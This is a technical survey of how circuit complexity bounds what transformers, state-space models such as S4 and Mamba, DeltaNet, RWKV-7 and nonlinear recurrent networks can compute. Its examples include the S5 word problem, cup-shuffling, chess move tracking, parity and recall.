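a = (1 2 3 4 5) and b = (1 3 5 4 2)

Their inverses are a⁻¹ = (5 4 3 2 1) and b⁻¹ = (2 4 5 3 1). The table follows each object through the product aba⁻¹b⁻¹, from left to right.

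| Starting position | After a | After b | After a⁻¹ | After b⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The object from position 1 ends in position 3, the one from 3 in 2, the one from 2 in 5, the one from 5 in 4, and the one from 4 in 1. The product is therefore (1 3 2 5 4), again a 5-cycle. If the rightmost factor acts first, as in many textbooks, the product is instead (1 4 3 5 2), which also works because the proof requires only a 5-cycle.

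Let x and y be two input bits. Write down four permutations, the first and third of which depend on x and the others on y:

- a if x = 1, otherwise the identity
- b if y = 1, otherwise the identity
- a⁻¹ if x = 1, otherwise the identity
- b⁻¹ if y = 1, otherwise the identity

If x = 0, only b and b⁻¹ remain, and if y = 0, only a and a⁻¹ remain. In either case they cancel. If both bits are 1, the product is (1 3 2 5 4). So the product differs from the identity exactly when x AND y is true. Checking the object that started in position 1 is enough to read off the answer, because it ends in position 3 if both bits are 1 and in position 1 otherwise.

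### From formulas to words

To handle longer formulas, the construction nests this word of four permutations inside itself. In (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₃ AND x₄), for example, the outer AND needs one word whose product is a when x₁ AND x₂ is true, and another whose product is b when x₃ AND x₄ is true, but the word above has the product (1 3 2 5 4).

Renaming the positions solves this. If positions 2 and 3 exchange names, and positions 4 and 5 do too, then (1 3 2 5 4) becomes (1 2 3 4 5), which is a. Renaming the positions in every permutation of a word renames them in the product, so the word for x₁ AND x₂ becomes:

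- (1 3 2 5 4) if x₁ = 1
- (1 2 4 5 3) if x₂ = 1
- (1 4 5 2 3) if x₁ = 1
- (1 3 5 4 2) if x₂ = 1

Its product is a if both bits are 1 and the identity otherwise. Renaming the five objects can turn any 5-cycle into any other, so a similar word of four permutations, depending on x₃ and x₄, has the product b if both of those bits are 1 and the identity otherwise. Call the two words A and B. Reversing a word and inverting each permutation gives a word with the inverse product. The word A B A⁻¹ B⁻¹ therefore has 16 permutations, and its product is (1 3 2 5 4) if all four bits are 1. If x₃ = 0, for instance, B and B⁻¹ both have the identity as their product, so A and A⁻¹ cancel.

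NOT needs no extra permutations. Suppose a word has the product c when a formula is true and the identity when it is false. Multiplying the last permutation by c⁻¹ makes the product the identity when the formula is true and c⁻¹ when it is false. Since c⁻¹ is also a 5-cycle, renaming the five objects turns it into whichever 5-cycle the next step needs. OR follows from AND and NOT, because x OR y equals NOT ((NOT x) AND (NOT y)).

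Each level of AND or OR gates makes the word four times as long, so a formula of depth d becomes a word of at most 4^d permutations. A balanced tree of ANDs over 1,024 bits has depth 10 and gives a word of 4¹⁰ = 1,024² = 1,048,576 permutations. An NC1 circuit has depth k log₂ n for some constant k, so its word has at most n^(2k) permutations, which is polynomial in n. For a balanced formula of size s, Barrington's construction gives a word of about s² permutations. Cai and Lipton (1994) reduced this to about s^1.81 in *Subquadratic Simulations of Balanced Formulae by Branching Programs*.

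Each permutation in the word depends on a single input bit, so a circuit of very small constant depth can translate the input into the word. A TC0 circuit that solved the S5 word problem could therefore be combined with this translation to solve any problem in NC1, so the word problem is called hard for NC1. It is also in NC1, because a tree of multiplications, described below, solves it, and this makes it complete for NC1. Barrington also proves a uniform version of the theorem, in which a simple algorithm can generate the list of permutations.

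The word problem for A5 is complete too. All 5-cycles are even permutations, and they stay even after renaming the objects or multiplying by another 5-cycle, so the construction stays inside A5. Barrington extends the result to every finite non-solvable group. In such a group, the commutator of two elements may not have a convenient form, so the proof writes the required element as a product of several commutators. For a group of g elements, this multiplies the length by up to 4g at each level instead of 4, which is still a constant.

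Therefore, no fixed-depth transformer with log precision can solve the word problem for A5 or S5 at every input length unless TC0 = NC1.

Barrington's result surprised researchers because it refuted a 1983 conjecture by Allan Borodin and three co-authors that constant-width branching programs need exponential length to decide whether most of the input bits are 1. Such a program is a fixed list of instructions, each of which reads one input bit and updates a memory with a constant number of states. Barrington illustrates the intuition behind the conjecture with a chimpanzee that knows only a few symbols, sees one black or white square at a time, and cannot count. Majority is in NC1, however, so the chimpanzee can find the answer with only five symbols by following a polynomial-length list of instructions, whose order makes the computation possible.

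### Multiplying neighbours in a tree

Because multiplication in a monoid is associative, a sequence can be multiplied in a tree of pairwise products. Each level multiplies neighbouring pairs in parallel and halves the length of the sequence, so 1,024 permutations reduce to a single product after 10 levels. The tree of XOR gates for parity is the same algorithm applied to Z2.

A small circuit of fixed size can do one multiplication. Barrington represents a function on w states by w² bits, each recording whether the function takes state i to state j, so a function on five positions needs 25 bits. The product of f and g takes position i to position k if f takes i to j and g takes j to k for some j. A circuit can check the five values of j with one level of AND gates and combine the results with three levels of two-input OR gates. Each multiplication then has depth 4, and the tree for 1,024 permutations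 has depth 40. Since the depth grows as log n, the word problem of every finite monoid is in NC1.

Liu and colleagues turn the tree into a transformer that tracks any finite automaton over T updates in ⌈log₂ T⌉ layers. Each position stores a function on the automaton's states, initially the effect of its own update. In layer l, one attention head copies the position's own function, another copies the function stored 2^(l−1) positions back, and the feedforward network composes the two. At position 8, the stored function covers updates 7 and 8 after the first layer, 5 to 8 after the second and 1 to 8 after the third. All positions do this in parallel, so the network computes the state after every update, not just the last.

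This network needs two heads, and for an automaton with five states its vectors have 12 entries. Each head must put nearly all its attention on one position, so the largest weights grow slightly faster than T. Each additional layer doubles the length the construction can handle, and 12 layers are enough for 4,096 updates.

A wide enough network could use far fewer layers. A lookup table for whole sequences, for example, would need only constant depth, but exponentially many entries. A network with √T layers could process √T updates in each, but Liu and colleagues find that its width must still grow exponentially in √T unless the automaton has some special structure. A useful shortcut has to reduce depth while keeping the width polynomial in T.

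### Constant-depth shortcuts for solvable automata

One layer is enough for the 60-position dial. An attention head gives every update the same weight, so its output is the sum of the turns divided by a known number. The feedforward network then looks up the sum modulo 60. In Liu and colleagues' construction, this network has 4 × 60 × T units for T updates, or 245,760 for 1,024 updates, because it stores a separate answer for each possible sum. A periodic activation function such as a sine would remove the dependence on T.

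Non-commutative groups can have shortcuts too, if they are solvable. Suppose a walker on a ring of 12 positions receives the instructions "step" and "turn round". The order matters, because "step, turn, step, step, turn, step" brings the walker back to the start, while the same six instructions with both turns at the end move it four positions forward. One layer can find the direction of every step by counting the turns before it modulo 2. The next layer adds up the steps, signed by direction, modulo 12.

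Barrington does the same for every solvable group. The group A4 shows how. Let c be the 3-cycle (1 2 3). Every even permutation of four objects is a power of c followed by v, where v is one of the four permutations that remain after the first round of commutators. A sequence of them is then c^e₁v₁, c^e₂v₂, and so on, with exponents that count modulo 3. Write bᵢ for c raised to the sum of the first i exponents. The product of the whole sequence of length k equals

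(b₁v₁b₁⁻¹)(b₂v₂b₂⁻¹) … (b_k v_k b_k⁻¹) b_k

because each bᵢ⁻¹ bᵢ₊₁ in the middle reduces to the next power of c. Finding all the bᵢ takes only counting modulo 3. Every bracket is again one of the four special permutations, and since these commute, multiplying them takes only two parity counts. Adding the dial in A4 × Z5 requires one more count, modulo 5. TC0 circuits can do all of these in constant depth.

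For a general solvable group, the proof removes one commutative layer at a time in this way. The number of layers depends on the group but not on the sequence length. A5 has no such layers because its commutators generate the whole group.

Many automata also have updates that destroy information, so their monoids are not groups. For these, Liu and colleagues use a 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes, which generalises the factorisation of whole numbers into primes. The theorem breaks a finite automaton into a chain of simpler ones, each of which receives the input and the states of those before it. An automaton is solvable if all the groups that appear in this decomposition are solvable. In that case the parts reduce to two types, counters modulo a prime and memory units that store the last value written. A single attention head can simulate a memory unit by attending to the most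 recent write.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a transformer whose depth does not depend on T can track any solvable automaton. The theorem has several conditions:

- The depth may grow with the number of states |Q|, up to a constant times |Q|² log |Q|.
- The feedforward width grows in proportion to T and can be doubly exponential in |Q|.
- Numbers have about log T bits, and the largest weights grow roughly as T log T.
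- The network may differ from one length to the next.

These are worst-case bounds, and for a small automaton the tree may need fewer layers. With four states, |Q|² log₂ |Q| is 32, before multiplying by the unknown constant, while the tree takes only 10 layers for 1,024 updates. The theorem also gives no procedure for finding the decomposition. Some automata need far fewer layers than the bound. For a corridor with a wall at each end, where a step into a wall has no effect, two layers are enough for any length if the feedforward network can take maxima.

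Liu and colleagues use Barrington's theorem to show that, unless TC0 = NC1, no transformer with O(log T) bits of precision, constant depth and polynomial width can track a non-solvable automaton for every sufficiently large T. They say the smallest such automaton has 60 states, one for each element of A5. But an automaton that tracks one ball under five cups has only five states, and if its updates are the even shuffles of the cups, they form the same group. No smaller automaton is non-solvable, because every group of permutations of four or fewer states is solvable.

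### Cups, code and chess

A cup game with five cups contains the S5 word problem, because every permutation of five objects is a product of at most four swaps. For example, the 5-cycle (1 2 3 4 5) results from swapping positions 1 and 2, then 1 and 3, then 1 and 4, then 1 and 5. Any word in S5 therefore becomes a list of swaps at most four times as long, and the final position of one ball is enough to recover the answer to Barrington's formulas.

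Merrill and colleagues give two examples of this problem. In a Python program, a list x holds five numbers, and each line swaps two of them, such as x[1] and x[3]. In a story, Alice, Bob, Carl, Dan and Emma have one coin each, all dimes except Carl's, and pairs of people trade coins. A model that can identify who has the odd coin after any series of trades solves an NC1-complete problem. With four people, the trades generate only S4, and the problem is in TC0. If the number of people grows with the length of the story, the problem may become harder than with five. Barrington reports a result by Stephen Cook and Pierre McKenzie that multiplying permutations of n objects is complete for L, which contains NC1.

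Chess is a less obvious case. Merrill and colleagues consider the task of computing the final position from a starting position and a list of moves in UCI notation, which gives each move's source and target squares but does not name the piece. To encode S5, they put a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. Rooks and queens can both move in straight lines, so the same moves swap the pieces on two squares whichever pieces they are.

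To exchange the pieces on a8 and c8, Black plays a8 to a7, c8 to c6, a7 to c7, c6 to a6, c7 to c8 and a6 to a8, while White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1. Each swap is a fixed sequence of 12 moves, and each permutation is a few swaps. The rook is on a8 at the end exactly when the permutations return the first object to its original place. Translating each permutation into moves takes only a table lookup, so tracking chess in this notation is hard for NC1. It is also in NC1, because a chessboard has finitely many positions, although the multiplication circuits in the tree would be extremely large. The moves are legal if we ignore the rule that repeated positions lead to a draw.

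Standard chess notation also names the type of piece that moves. Merrill and colleagues note that this may make tracking easier, and it clearly would in their own construction, where Black has only one rook. The last black rook move in the list gives the rook's square, and if there is no such move, the rook is still on a8.

The wording matters in the same way for stories. Merrill and colleagues point out that the format of an entity-tracking test by Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster (2023) is not complete for NC1, although their own coin story is. The coin story becomes easy if every trade names the coin and its new owner, as in "Carl's coin goes to Alice". The answer is then in the last sentence that mentions the coin, which a single attention head can find. "Alice and Carl trade coins" does not name the coins, so whether the trade moves the odd coin depends on all the earlier trades.

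## State-space models and other linear recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a text one token at a time and keeps a state, a fixed-size list of numbers that it updates after each token. This seems a natural design for following coins and cups, and older recurrent networks can track five cups with a single layer. State-space models are newer recurrent networks with a simpler update that graphics processors can compute in parallel. The best known are S4, which Albert Gu and colleagues introduced in 2021, and Mamba, which Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023. The simpler update gives both the same circuit limit as transformers.

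### The recurrence and its unrolled form

One layer of a linear recurrent network receives a vector xᵢ for each token and computes the states

hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ

starting from h₀ = 0. The transition matrix Aᵢ transforms the old state, and Bᵢ adds information from the new token. Both matrices may depend on the token. The layer's output is a linear function of hᵢ and xᵢ, which passes through a nonlinear function on its way to the next layer. No nonlinear function acts on the state from one token to the next.

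Substituting the recurrence into itself turns the state into a sum. For three tokens it is

h₃ = A₃A₂B₁x₁ + A₃B₂x₂ + B₃x₃

and in general, with j running from 1 to i,

hᵢ = Σⱼ (Aᵢ Aᵢ₋₁ ⋯ Aⱼ₊₁) Bⱼxⱼ

Token j's contribution to the state is multiplied by the transition matrix Aᵢ of every later token i. For example, if the state is a single number and every Aᵢ is 1/2, each contribution halves at every step.

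Merrill and colleagues turn this sum into a circuit much like the one for an attention layer. The circuit first computes the matrices for every token, then the products of transition matrices for all pairs of positions at once (523,776 products for 1,024 tokens). Finally, it multiplies each product by its Bⱼxⱼ and adds the results with threshold gates. Every step takes constant depth, except perhaps computing the products of transition matrices. A tree of pairwise multiplications would do that in logarithmic depth, as it does for shuffles, but constant depth may be possible if the matrices have some structure that allows a shortcut.

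### Why S4 and Mamba stay inside TC0

S4 uses the same transition matrix A for every token, so the product of m matrices is the power Aᵐ. A circuit can compute this power without multiplying m times, because every d × d matrix satisfies its characteristic equation, a polynomial equation of degree d. If r(x) is the remainder when xᵐ is divided by the characteristic polynomial, then Aᵐ = r(A), and r has only d coefficients however large m is. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0) has the characteristic polynomial x² − x − 1. Dividing x⁵ by it leaves 5x + 3, so A⁵ = 5A + 3I, which has rows (8, 5) and (5, 3).

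The main step is therefore dividing polynomials, which uniform TC0 circuits can do. Carlo Mereghetti and Beatrice Palano proved in 2000 that threshold circuits can compute powers of integer matrices. Merrill and colleagues extend this result to matrices of floating-point numbers with about log n bits by first scaling the numbers to integers, as in the proof for transformers.

In Mamba, the transition matrix changes with the token but is always diagonal, so each number in the state is multiplied by its own factor between 0 and 1. The product of diagonal matrices is also diagonal, and each of its entries is a product of up to n numbers. William Hesse proved in 2001 that uniform TC0 circuits can compute such products.

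The proof works with remainders modulo many small primes, where multiplying numbers becomes adding exponents. Modulo 7, the powers 3¹ to 3⁶ are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every nonzero remainder is a power of 3. To multiply 3, 5 and 6, the circuit looks up their exponents, 1, 5 and 3, and adds them to get 9, which is 3 modulo 6. The answer is 3³, or 6 modulo 7, which matches 3 × 5 × 6 = 90 = 12 × 7 + 6. Threshold gates can add n exponents in constant depth, and the remainders for enough primes determine the product. Converting the remainders back to binary is the harder part of the proof.

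With a fixed number of layers and log precision, S4 and Mamba therefore compute only functions in L-uniform TC0, so neither can solve the word problem for the symmetric group S5 at every length unless TC0 = NC1. The result also covers transition matrices of the form W D W⁻¹, where W is fixed and only the diagonal matrix D depends on the token, because each W⁻¹ cancels the next W in the product. All such matrices commute.

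The theorems are about the unrolled sum, which equals the recurrence in exact arithmetic. A real network rounds after every token, so the two can differ, but Merrill and colleagues assume the difference is negligible. The theorems therefore do not cover a network that uses its own rounding errors to compute something. Li and colleagues left a similar gap open for transformers.

### In what sense the state is an illusion

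Merrill and colleagues call the state in these models an illusion because S4 and Mamba, despite updating it token by token, have the same limit as transformers on hard state tracking. The state can still store information, such as the last value written or a running count. The word problems of groups such as Z60 and A4 × Z5 are in TC0, so the theorem does not rule them out, but it does not show that S4 or Mamba can solve them.

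In a 2021 paper, Gu and colleagues claimed that linear state-space models can simulate recurrent networks in general, including those that track five cups. This is compatible with the result of Merrill and colleagues, because the 2021 proof allows infinitely many layers, while Merrill and colleagues fix the number of layers and let the text grow. Each added layer allows another round of nonlinear processing, since a nonlinear function acts between layers, but if TC0 ≠ NC1, no fixed number of layers is enough to track the cups in texts of every length.

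The limit does not apply to recurrent networks whose update includes the nonlinear function, as in hᵢ = sgn(Ahᵢ₋₁ + Bxᵢ), where sgn keeps only the sign of each number. One such layer can recognise any regular language, meaning any set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. However, the nonlinear update is much harder to run in parallel, and a linear update can also avoid the limit.

### Transition matrices that do not commute

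Merrill and colleagues construct a variant of S4 in which each token selects its own full transition matrix. To track a ball under one of five cups, the state has five entries, with a 1 at the ball's position and 0 elsewhere. The token "swap 1 and 3" selects the matrix that exchanges entries 1 and 3. A start token sets the ball's initial position, and later tokens only multiply the state by their matrices, so the product of the swap matrices moves the 1 to its final position. The same construction works for every finite automaton and uses only the numbers 0 and 1. Since tracking the ball includes the S5 word problem, one such layer solves an NC1-complete problem.

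Mamba's transition matrices also depend on the token, but they are diagonal and therefore commute, so their product does not depend on token order. Order still affects the state somewhat, because each token's factor multiplies only the contributions of earlier tokens. This is enough to remember the last value written, but not to track a sequence of shuffles.

Matrices that do not commute are not always enough to get past TC0 either. Upper triangular matrices, which have zeros below the diagonal, generally do not commute. Each entry of a product of n such matrices is a sum over routes through the state. Routes move in only one direction, so with d × d matrices each changes position at most d − 1 times, and the number of routes is polynomial in n. Each route contributes a product of n numbers, and TC0 circuits can compute these products and add them. To get past TC0, information must be able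 to move both ways between entries of the state, as it does in a swap.

Using a full matrix for every token takes a lot of compute, and a long product of arbitrary matrices can grow or shrink so fast that training fails. Practical designs therefore need matrices that take little compute to apply and keep the state stable, but can still swap entries of the state.

### DeltaNet and the negative eigenvalue

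DeltaNet stores values under keys. For each token the network computes a key vector k, a value vector v and a strength β, and updates its state, a matrix H, by

H_new = (I − βkkᵀ)H + βkvᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and kkᵀ is the matrix of all products of two entries of k. If k has length 1 and β = 1, the update erases whatever was stored under k and writes v there. The transition matrix I − βkkᵀ is not diagonal, but the network only has to compute the vector k and the number β to specify it.

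Suppose the state has two entries and k = (1, −1)/√2. Then kkᵀ has rows (1/2, −1/2) and (−1/2, 1/2), and the transition matrices for two values of β are as follows.

| β | First row | Second row | Effect on the state (1, 0) | Effect on the state (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

With β = 1, the matrix replaces both entries with their average, so the position of the 1 can no longer be recovered. With β = 2, it swaps the entries without losing information.

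An eigenvalue of a matrix is a factor by which the matrix multiplies some vector without otherwise changing it. Here the vector (1, 1) has eigenvalue 1, and (1, −1) has eigenvalue 1 − β, so each step multiplies the difference between the two entries by 1 − β. A swap flips the sign of the difference, which requires the eigenvalue −1. If β is at most 1, the difference can shrink but never changes sign. With β = 0.1, a hundred steps reduce it from 1 to about 0.00003.

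DeltaNet's original design kept 1 − β between 0 and 1, and Mamba's factors lie in the same range. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) extends the range to [−1, 1] without extra computation, by doubling β in DeltaNet and replacing each factor s in Mamba with 2s − 1. The matrices still cannot lengthen a vector, so the recurrence remains stable on long texts.

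A state of one number, h, can compute parity if the factor multiplying it can be negative. The state starts at 0. Each 1 in the input replaces h with −h + 1, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, and each 0 leaves h unchanged. On the string 10110110, the state is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and the last value is correct because the string has five ones.

Without such a factor, a network with a fixed number of layers and finite precision cannot compute parity. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn proved this in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) for diagonal transition matrices with no negative entries, which include Mamba's, and Grazzi and colleagues extended it to any matrices whose eigenvalues are all real and nonnegative. The proof uses the strings 1, 11, 111 and so on. Every token is the same, so the state depends on the powers of a single matrix. With nonnegative eigenvalues, each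 part of the state eventually settles down or grows steadily, so the rounded output stops changing while the parity keeps alternating.

Unlike the limit for S5, this theorem does not depend on any conjecture, but it does depend on its definition of precision. Sarrof and colleagues allow any number of digits before the point and a fixed number after it, so a network could count the ones by adding 1 each time. Determining whether a large count is odd is difficult because the layer normalises its output, which makes a count of 1,000 look almost the same as 1,001.

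Counting modulo 3 requires more than negative real eigenvalues. If a matrix has only real eigenvalues, its powers settle, after rounding, into at most two alternating values, and counting modulo 3 takes three. A rotation by 120 degrees would work, but a single matrix I − βkkᵀ cannot be a rotation. With β = 2 it is a reflection, and the product of two reflections is a rotation. Similarly, a permutation that moves m objects is a product of at most m − 1 swaps, each of which is a reflection. Grazzi and colleagues therefore study layers whose transition matrix is a product of several matrices of this kind, with computation that grows in proportion to their number.

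One such layer can track any finite automaton whose updates are all reversible. For other automata, Grazzi and colleagues use the Krohn–Rhodes decomposition, which takes up to 2^|Q| layers for an automaton with |Q| states, though they conjecture that a number of layers proportional to |Q| is enough.

When swaps appear one at a time in the text, as in the cup game, a single matrix I − 2kkᵀ per token is enough. One DeltaNet layer with the extended range can therefore follow five cups through a text of any length. If a source generates random swaps and then the ball's final position, the Bayes-optimal loss on that last token is zero, and such a layer can reach it. A transformer or Mamba with fixed depth and log precision cannot get every long sequence right unless TC0 = NC1. Circuit limits can therefore make the best predictors in two model families differ, though this argument does not show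 how often the weaker family errs.

### Linear recurrent networks and the class PNC1

The swap takes linear networks beyond TC0. In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use the complexity class PNC1 to show how far beyond TC0 these networks can go. PNC1 contains the problems that polynomial-size arithmetic circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. Each gate adds, subtracts or multiplies two integers, and the circuit accepts if its output is positive.

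PNC1 contains NC1, because for bits x AND y is the product xy, and NOT x is 1 − x. Arithmetic gates may be more powerful because they handle very large numbers in one step. Ten levels of squaring turn 2 into 2^1,024, a number with 1,025 binary digits. The class lies between two that are already familiar:

TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ PNC1 ⊆ L ⊆ P

Since TC0 might still equal P, the separations between recurrent networks below are all conditional.

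Merrill, Jiang and colleagues prove that linear recurrent networks recognise only languages in PNC1, whatever form their transition matrices take. The proof again uses the unrolled sum. A TC0 circuit computes the matrices from the tokens, and a tree of pairwise products multiplies them. Since the matrices have a fixed size, each product takes a fixed number of additions and multiplications, so the tree has logarithmic depth. The network accepts if its output is positive, the test that defines PNC1.

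DeltaNet and RWKV-7, a 2025 network by Bo Peng and colleagues, can solve PNC1-complete problems. Both use transition matrices that consist of a diagonal matrix plus the outer product of two vectors. The proof shows that four layers are enough to solve one such problem, deciding whether the product of n matrices of size 3 × 3 with entries −1, 0 and 1 has a positive top left entry.

In the RWKV-7 construction, each 3×3 matrix arrives as nine tokens, one per entry. The first three layers keep track of the position within the current matrix and the last 18 tokens. The fourth layer's state holds 18 numbers, nine for the product so far and nine for the next product. For each token, the layer computes one entry of the next product by overwriting one number with a weighted sum of three others. While the tokens of one matrix arrive, the layer multiplies the product so far by the previous matrix, and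 the output step multiplies by the last matrix.

This theorem needs much higher precision than the swap. If all the entries are 1, the product of n matrices has entries of 3^(n−1), so 1,000 matrices require about 1,580 bits per number. The theorem also allows DeltaNet's β to be any rational number, while the extended range of Grazzi and colleagues stops at 2. For log precision, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues prove a slightly tighter upper bound. At that precision, the output has only polynomially many possible values, so constant-depth circuits can find it by checking whether the result of an arithmetic circuit equals each one.

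Permutation-diagonal networks, which Aleksandar Terzić and colleagues proposed in 2025, stay inside NC1. Their transition matrix scales each number in the state and then permutes the numbers. A product of such matrices has the same form, with each number multiplied by the factors along its route. An NC1 circuit can find the routes by composing the permutations in a tree, and then multiply the factors. The permutations can include swaps, so these networks can solve the S5 word problem, which makes them NC1-complete.

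In DeltaNet and RWKV-7, one number in the state can contribute to several others at each update. The number of paths through the state can therefore double with each token, and the product of the update matrices sums over exponentially many paths. If NC1 ≠ PNC1, these networks can solve problems that permutation-diagonal networks cannot.

### Nonlinear updates and the price in parallel time

In a nonlinear recurrent network, the new state can be any suitable function of the old state and the token, such as one computed by a small feedforward network. A Turing machine can simulate the network by reading the input from left to right and storing only the current state. The problems the network solves are therefore in L if the state has about log n bits, and in P if it has polynomially many bits.

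Merrill, Jiang and colleagues show that nonlinear networks can solve complete problems for both classes. For L, the task is to decide whether a path leads from one given node to another in a graph where each node has at most one outgoing edge and the text lists the edges in order of their starting nodes. The network keeps the current node in its state and, when it reads an edge that starts there, replaces it with the node at the edge's end. If the start is 1, the target is 6 and the edges are 1→3, 2→5, 3→4 and 4→6, the current node after each edge is 3, 3, 4 and 6.

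This takes one layer with log precision. A linear network cannot do it the same way, because its transition matrix depends on the token but not on the state, so the layer cannot check whether the current node matches the start of the edge. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues prove that no linear network can solve the problem by any other method either, unless every problem in L has circuits much shallower than the best known ones.

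With polynomial precision, a single number can store a stack of bits. To add a bit v, the network replaces the number s with v + s/2, so the newest bit is 1 exactly when the result is at least 1. Removing a bit reverses this step. A network with several such stacks can simulate a Turing machine and solve a P-complete problem.

The extra power of nonlinear recurrent networks makes them slower to run in parallel. In a linear network, a block of tokens changes the state by h → Ah + b, so the pair (A, b) summarises the block. Two neighbouring blocks combine into the pair (A₂A₁, A₂b₁ + b₂), which is the same size. A parallel scan merges blocks in a tree and computes all n states in a number of steps proportional to log n. A nonlinear update usually has no such short summary, so the network has to process the tokens in order.

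Merrill, Jiang and colleagues measure parallel time by the depth of circuits with two-input gates, since real chips cannot connect a gate to arbitrarily many wires. By this measure, transformers also need logarithmic depth. A nonlinear network with log precision needs depth proportional to (log n)², unless all problems in L have shallower circuits. For texts of 64K to 1M tokens, log₂ n is 16 to 20, so the nonlinear network's parallel time would be 16 to 20 times a transformer's, ignoring constant factors.

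Linear recurrent networks need depth of at most about log n times log\* n, where log\* n is the number of times the logarithm must be taken to reach 1 or less. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues give log\* n as 3 for the same text lengths. Under the definition here it is 4 or 5, which is still small.

| Update of the state | Precision | Class | Complete problem it can solve | Depth with two-input gates |
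|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same matrix for every token (S4) | log n bits | TC0 | – | log n |
| Diagonal matrix (Mamba) | log n bits | TC0 | – | log n |
| Permutation times diagonal | polynomial | NC1 | S5 word problem | log n |
| Diagonal plus correction (DeltaNet, RWKV-7) | polynomial | PNC1 | Sign of an entry in a product of 3 × 3 matrices | log n · log\* n |
| Nonlinear | log n bits | L | Paths in a sorted graph | log² n |
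| Nonlinear | polynomial | P | Simulating a polynomial-time Turing machine | No power of log n is enough, unless NC = P |

In the last row, NC is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve in depth at most some power of log n.

Some researchers have tried to parallelise nonlinear recurrent networks with Newton's method, which starts from a guess for all the states at once and repeatedly corrects them using linear approximations. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, doubt that this works at scale because the approximations take a lot of memory, the number of rounds a network needs isn't known in advance, and using only diagonal matrices to save memory removes much of the expressive power. Their own nonlinear layers process tokens in order, so they also test language models with only one such layer.

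Recurrent networks can solve the complete problems in the last three rows of the table only if their numerical precision grows with the length of the text. With a fixed number of bits, any recurrent network has finitely many states, so it is a finite automaton. Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026), in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, find that state-space models with fixed-width numbers recognise only regular languages, and that the type of gate determines which ones. At fixed precision, a linear recurrent network that can recognise every regular language can therefore recognise every language a nonlinear one can, although it may need many more layers or a larger state.

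### State-space models and transformers inside TC0

Transformers, S4 and Mamba share TC0 as an upper bound. Sarrof and colleagues find that transformers and state-space models can solve overlapping but distinct sets of problems within it.

Some state-space models, such as Mamba, have gates that depend on the token and are never negative. At finite precision, the regular languages these models can handle are exactly the star-free ones, which a finite automaton can recognise without counting modulo any number. Parity is the simplest regular language that is not star-free.

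The flip-flop task, a typical star-free problem, consists of instructions to write, read or ignore, each followed by a bit. The bit after "read" must match the one after the most recent "write". In "write 1, ignore 0, read", the next bit is 1. A state-space model can solve the task with two layers. The first stores the last instruction by multiplying its state by 0 at every instruction, which erases the old one, and by 1 at every bit. The second uses the stored instruction to replace its own stored bit after "write" and keep it otherwise. The same weights work at every length, and no number in the state grows.

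Transformers can also solve the task, but in Liu and colleagues' constructions the weights grow with the length of the text. Sarrof and colleagues recount that an idealised transformer with hard attention recognises exactly the star-free languages too. The advantage of state-space models here is therefore that they have a solution that works with fixed precision at any length, though nobody has proved that ordinary transformers cannot have one.

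State-space models and transformers can both recognize some non-regular languages, such as strings of equally many a's, b's and c's in that order. A state-space model can do this by keeping running counts with a recurrence factor of 1. Both architectures can also check nested brackets if the nesting depth is limited. A state-space model can do so in two layers by storing the last open bracket at each depth.

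Transformers can express parity in principle, while Mamba cannot at finite precision. This comparison is not quite equal, since an attention head that averages over n positions needs more digits as n grows. Copying a long string is also in TC0, and transformers have a memory advantage there because they can look up any earlier token, while a recurrent network has to fit the whole string into a state of fixed size.

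## Recall, and models that mix attention with recurrence

Transformers have the same memory advantage on recall, the task of fetching an item from earlier in the context by its position or key. Some recurrent networks can track shuffles that transformers probably cannot, so a model with both kinds of layer can solve problems that neither kind solves alone.

### Counting the states

Suppose a recurrent network with a 1,000-bit state reads a list of 2,000 random bits and is then asked for one of them, such as bit 1,204. The state has 2^1000 possible values and there are 2^2000 possible lists, so on average 2^1000 lists lead to each state. Any two lists that lead to the same state differ in at least one bit. If the question asks for that bit, the network gives the same answer for both lists, so it is wrong for one of them. A network that answers every question correctly therefore needs a different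 state for each list, which takes at least 2,000 bits.

The argument never uses the update rule. The network may have billions of parameters, a nonlinear update and any amount of training.

The same count also gives a lower bound on log loss. Suppose the question is about a random position. The Bayes-optimal predictor has zero loss on the answer, because the answer is in the text. A 1,000-bit state carries at most 1,000 bits of information about 2,000 independent bits, or half a bit for each on average, so the expected loss on the answer is at least 0.5 bits. A network can reach this bound by storing the first 1,000 bits and assigning probability 0.5 to each value of the others, so 0.5 bits is the bounded optimum for recurrent networks with a 1,000-bit state on this source.

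Two papers stated such limits for modern recurrent models in early 2024. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) consider copying a random string of L symbols from an alphabet of size D. A network with |S| possible states copies at most a fraction |S|/D^L of the strings correctly, which is one list in 2^1000 in the example above. In *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) study a task in which the model reads a list of key–value pairs, then several keys, and must return the values of those keys. They prove that any recurrent model that solves this task needs a state that grows at least in proportion to the input length.

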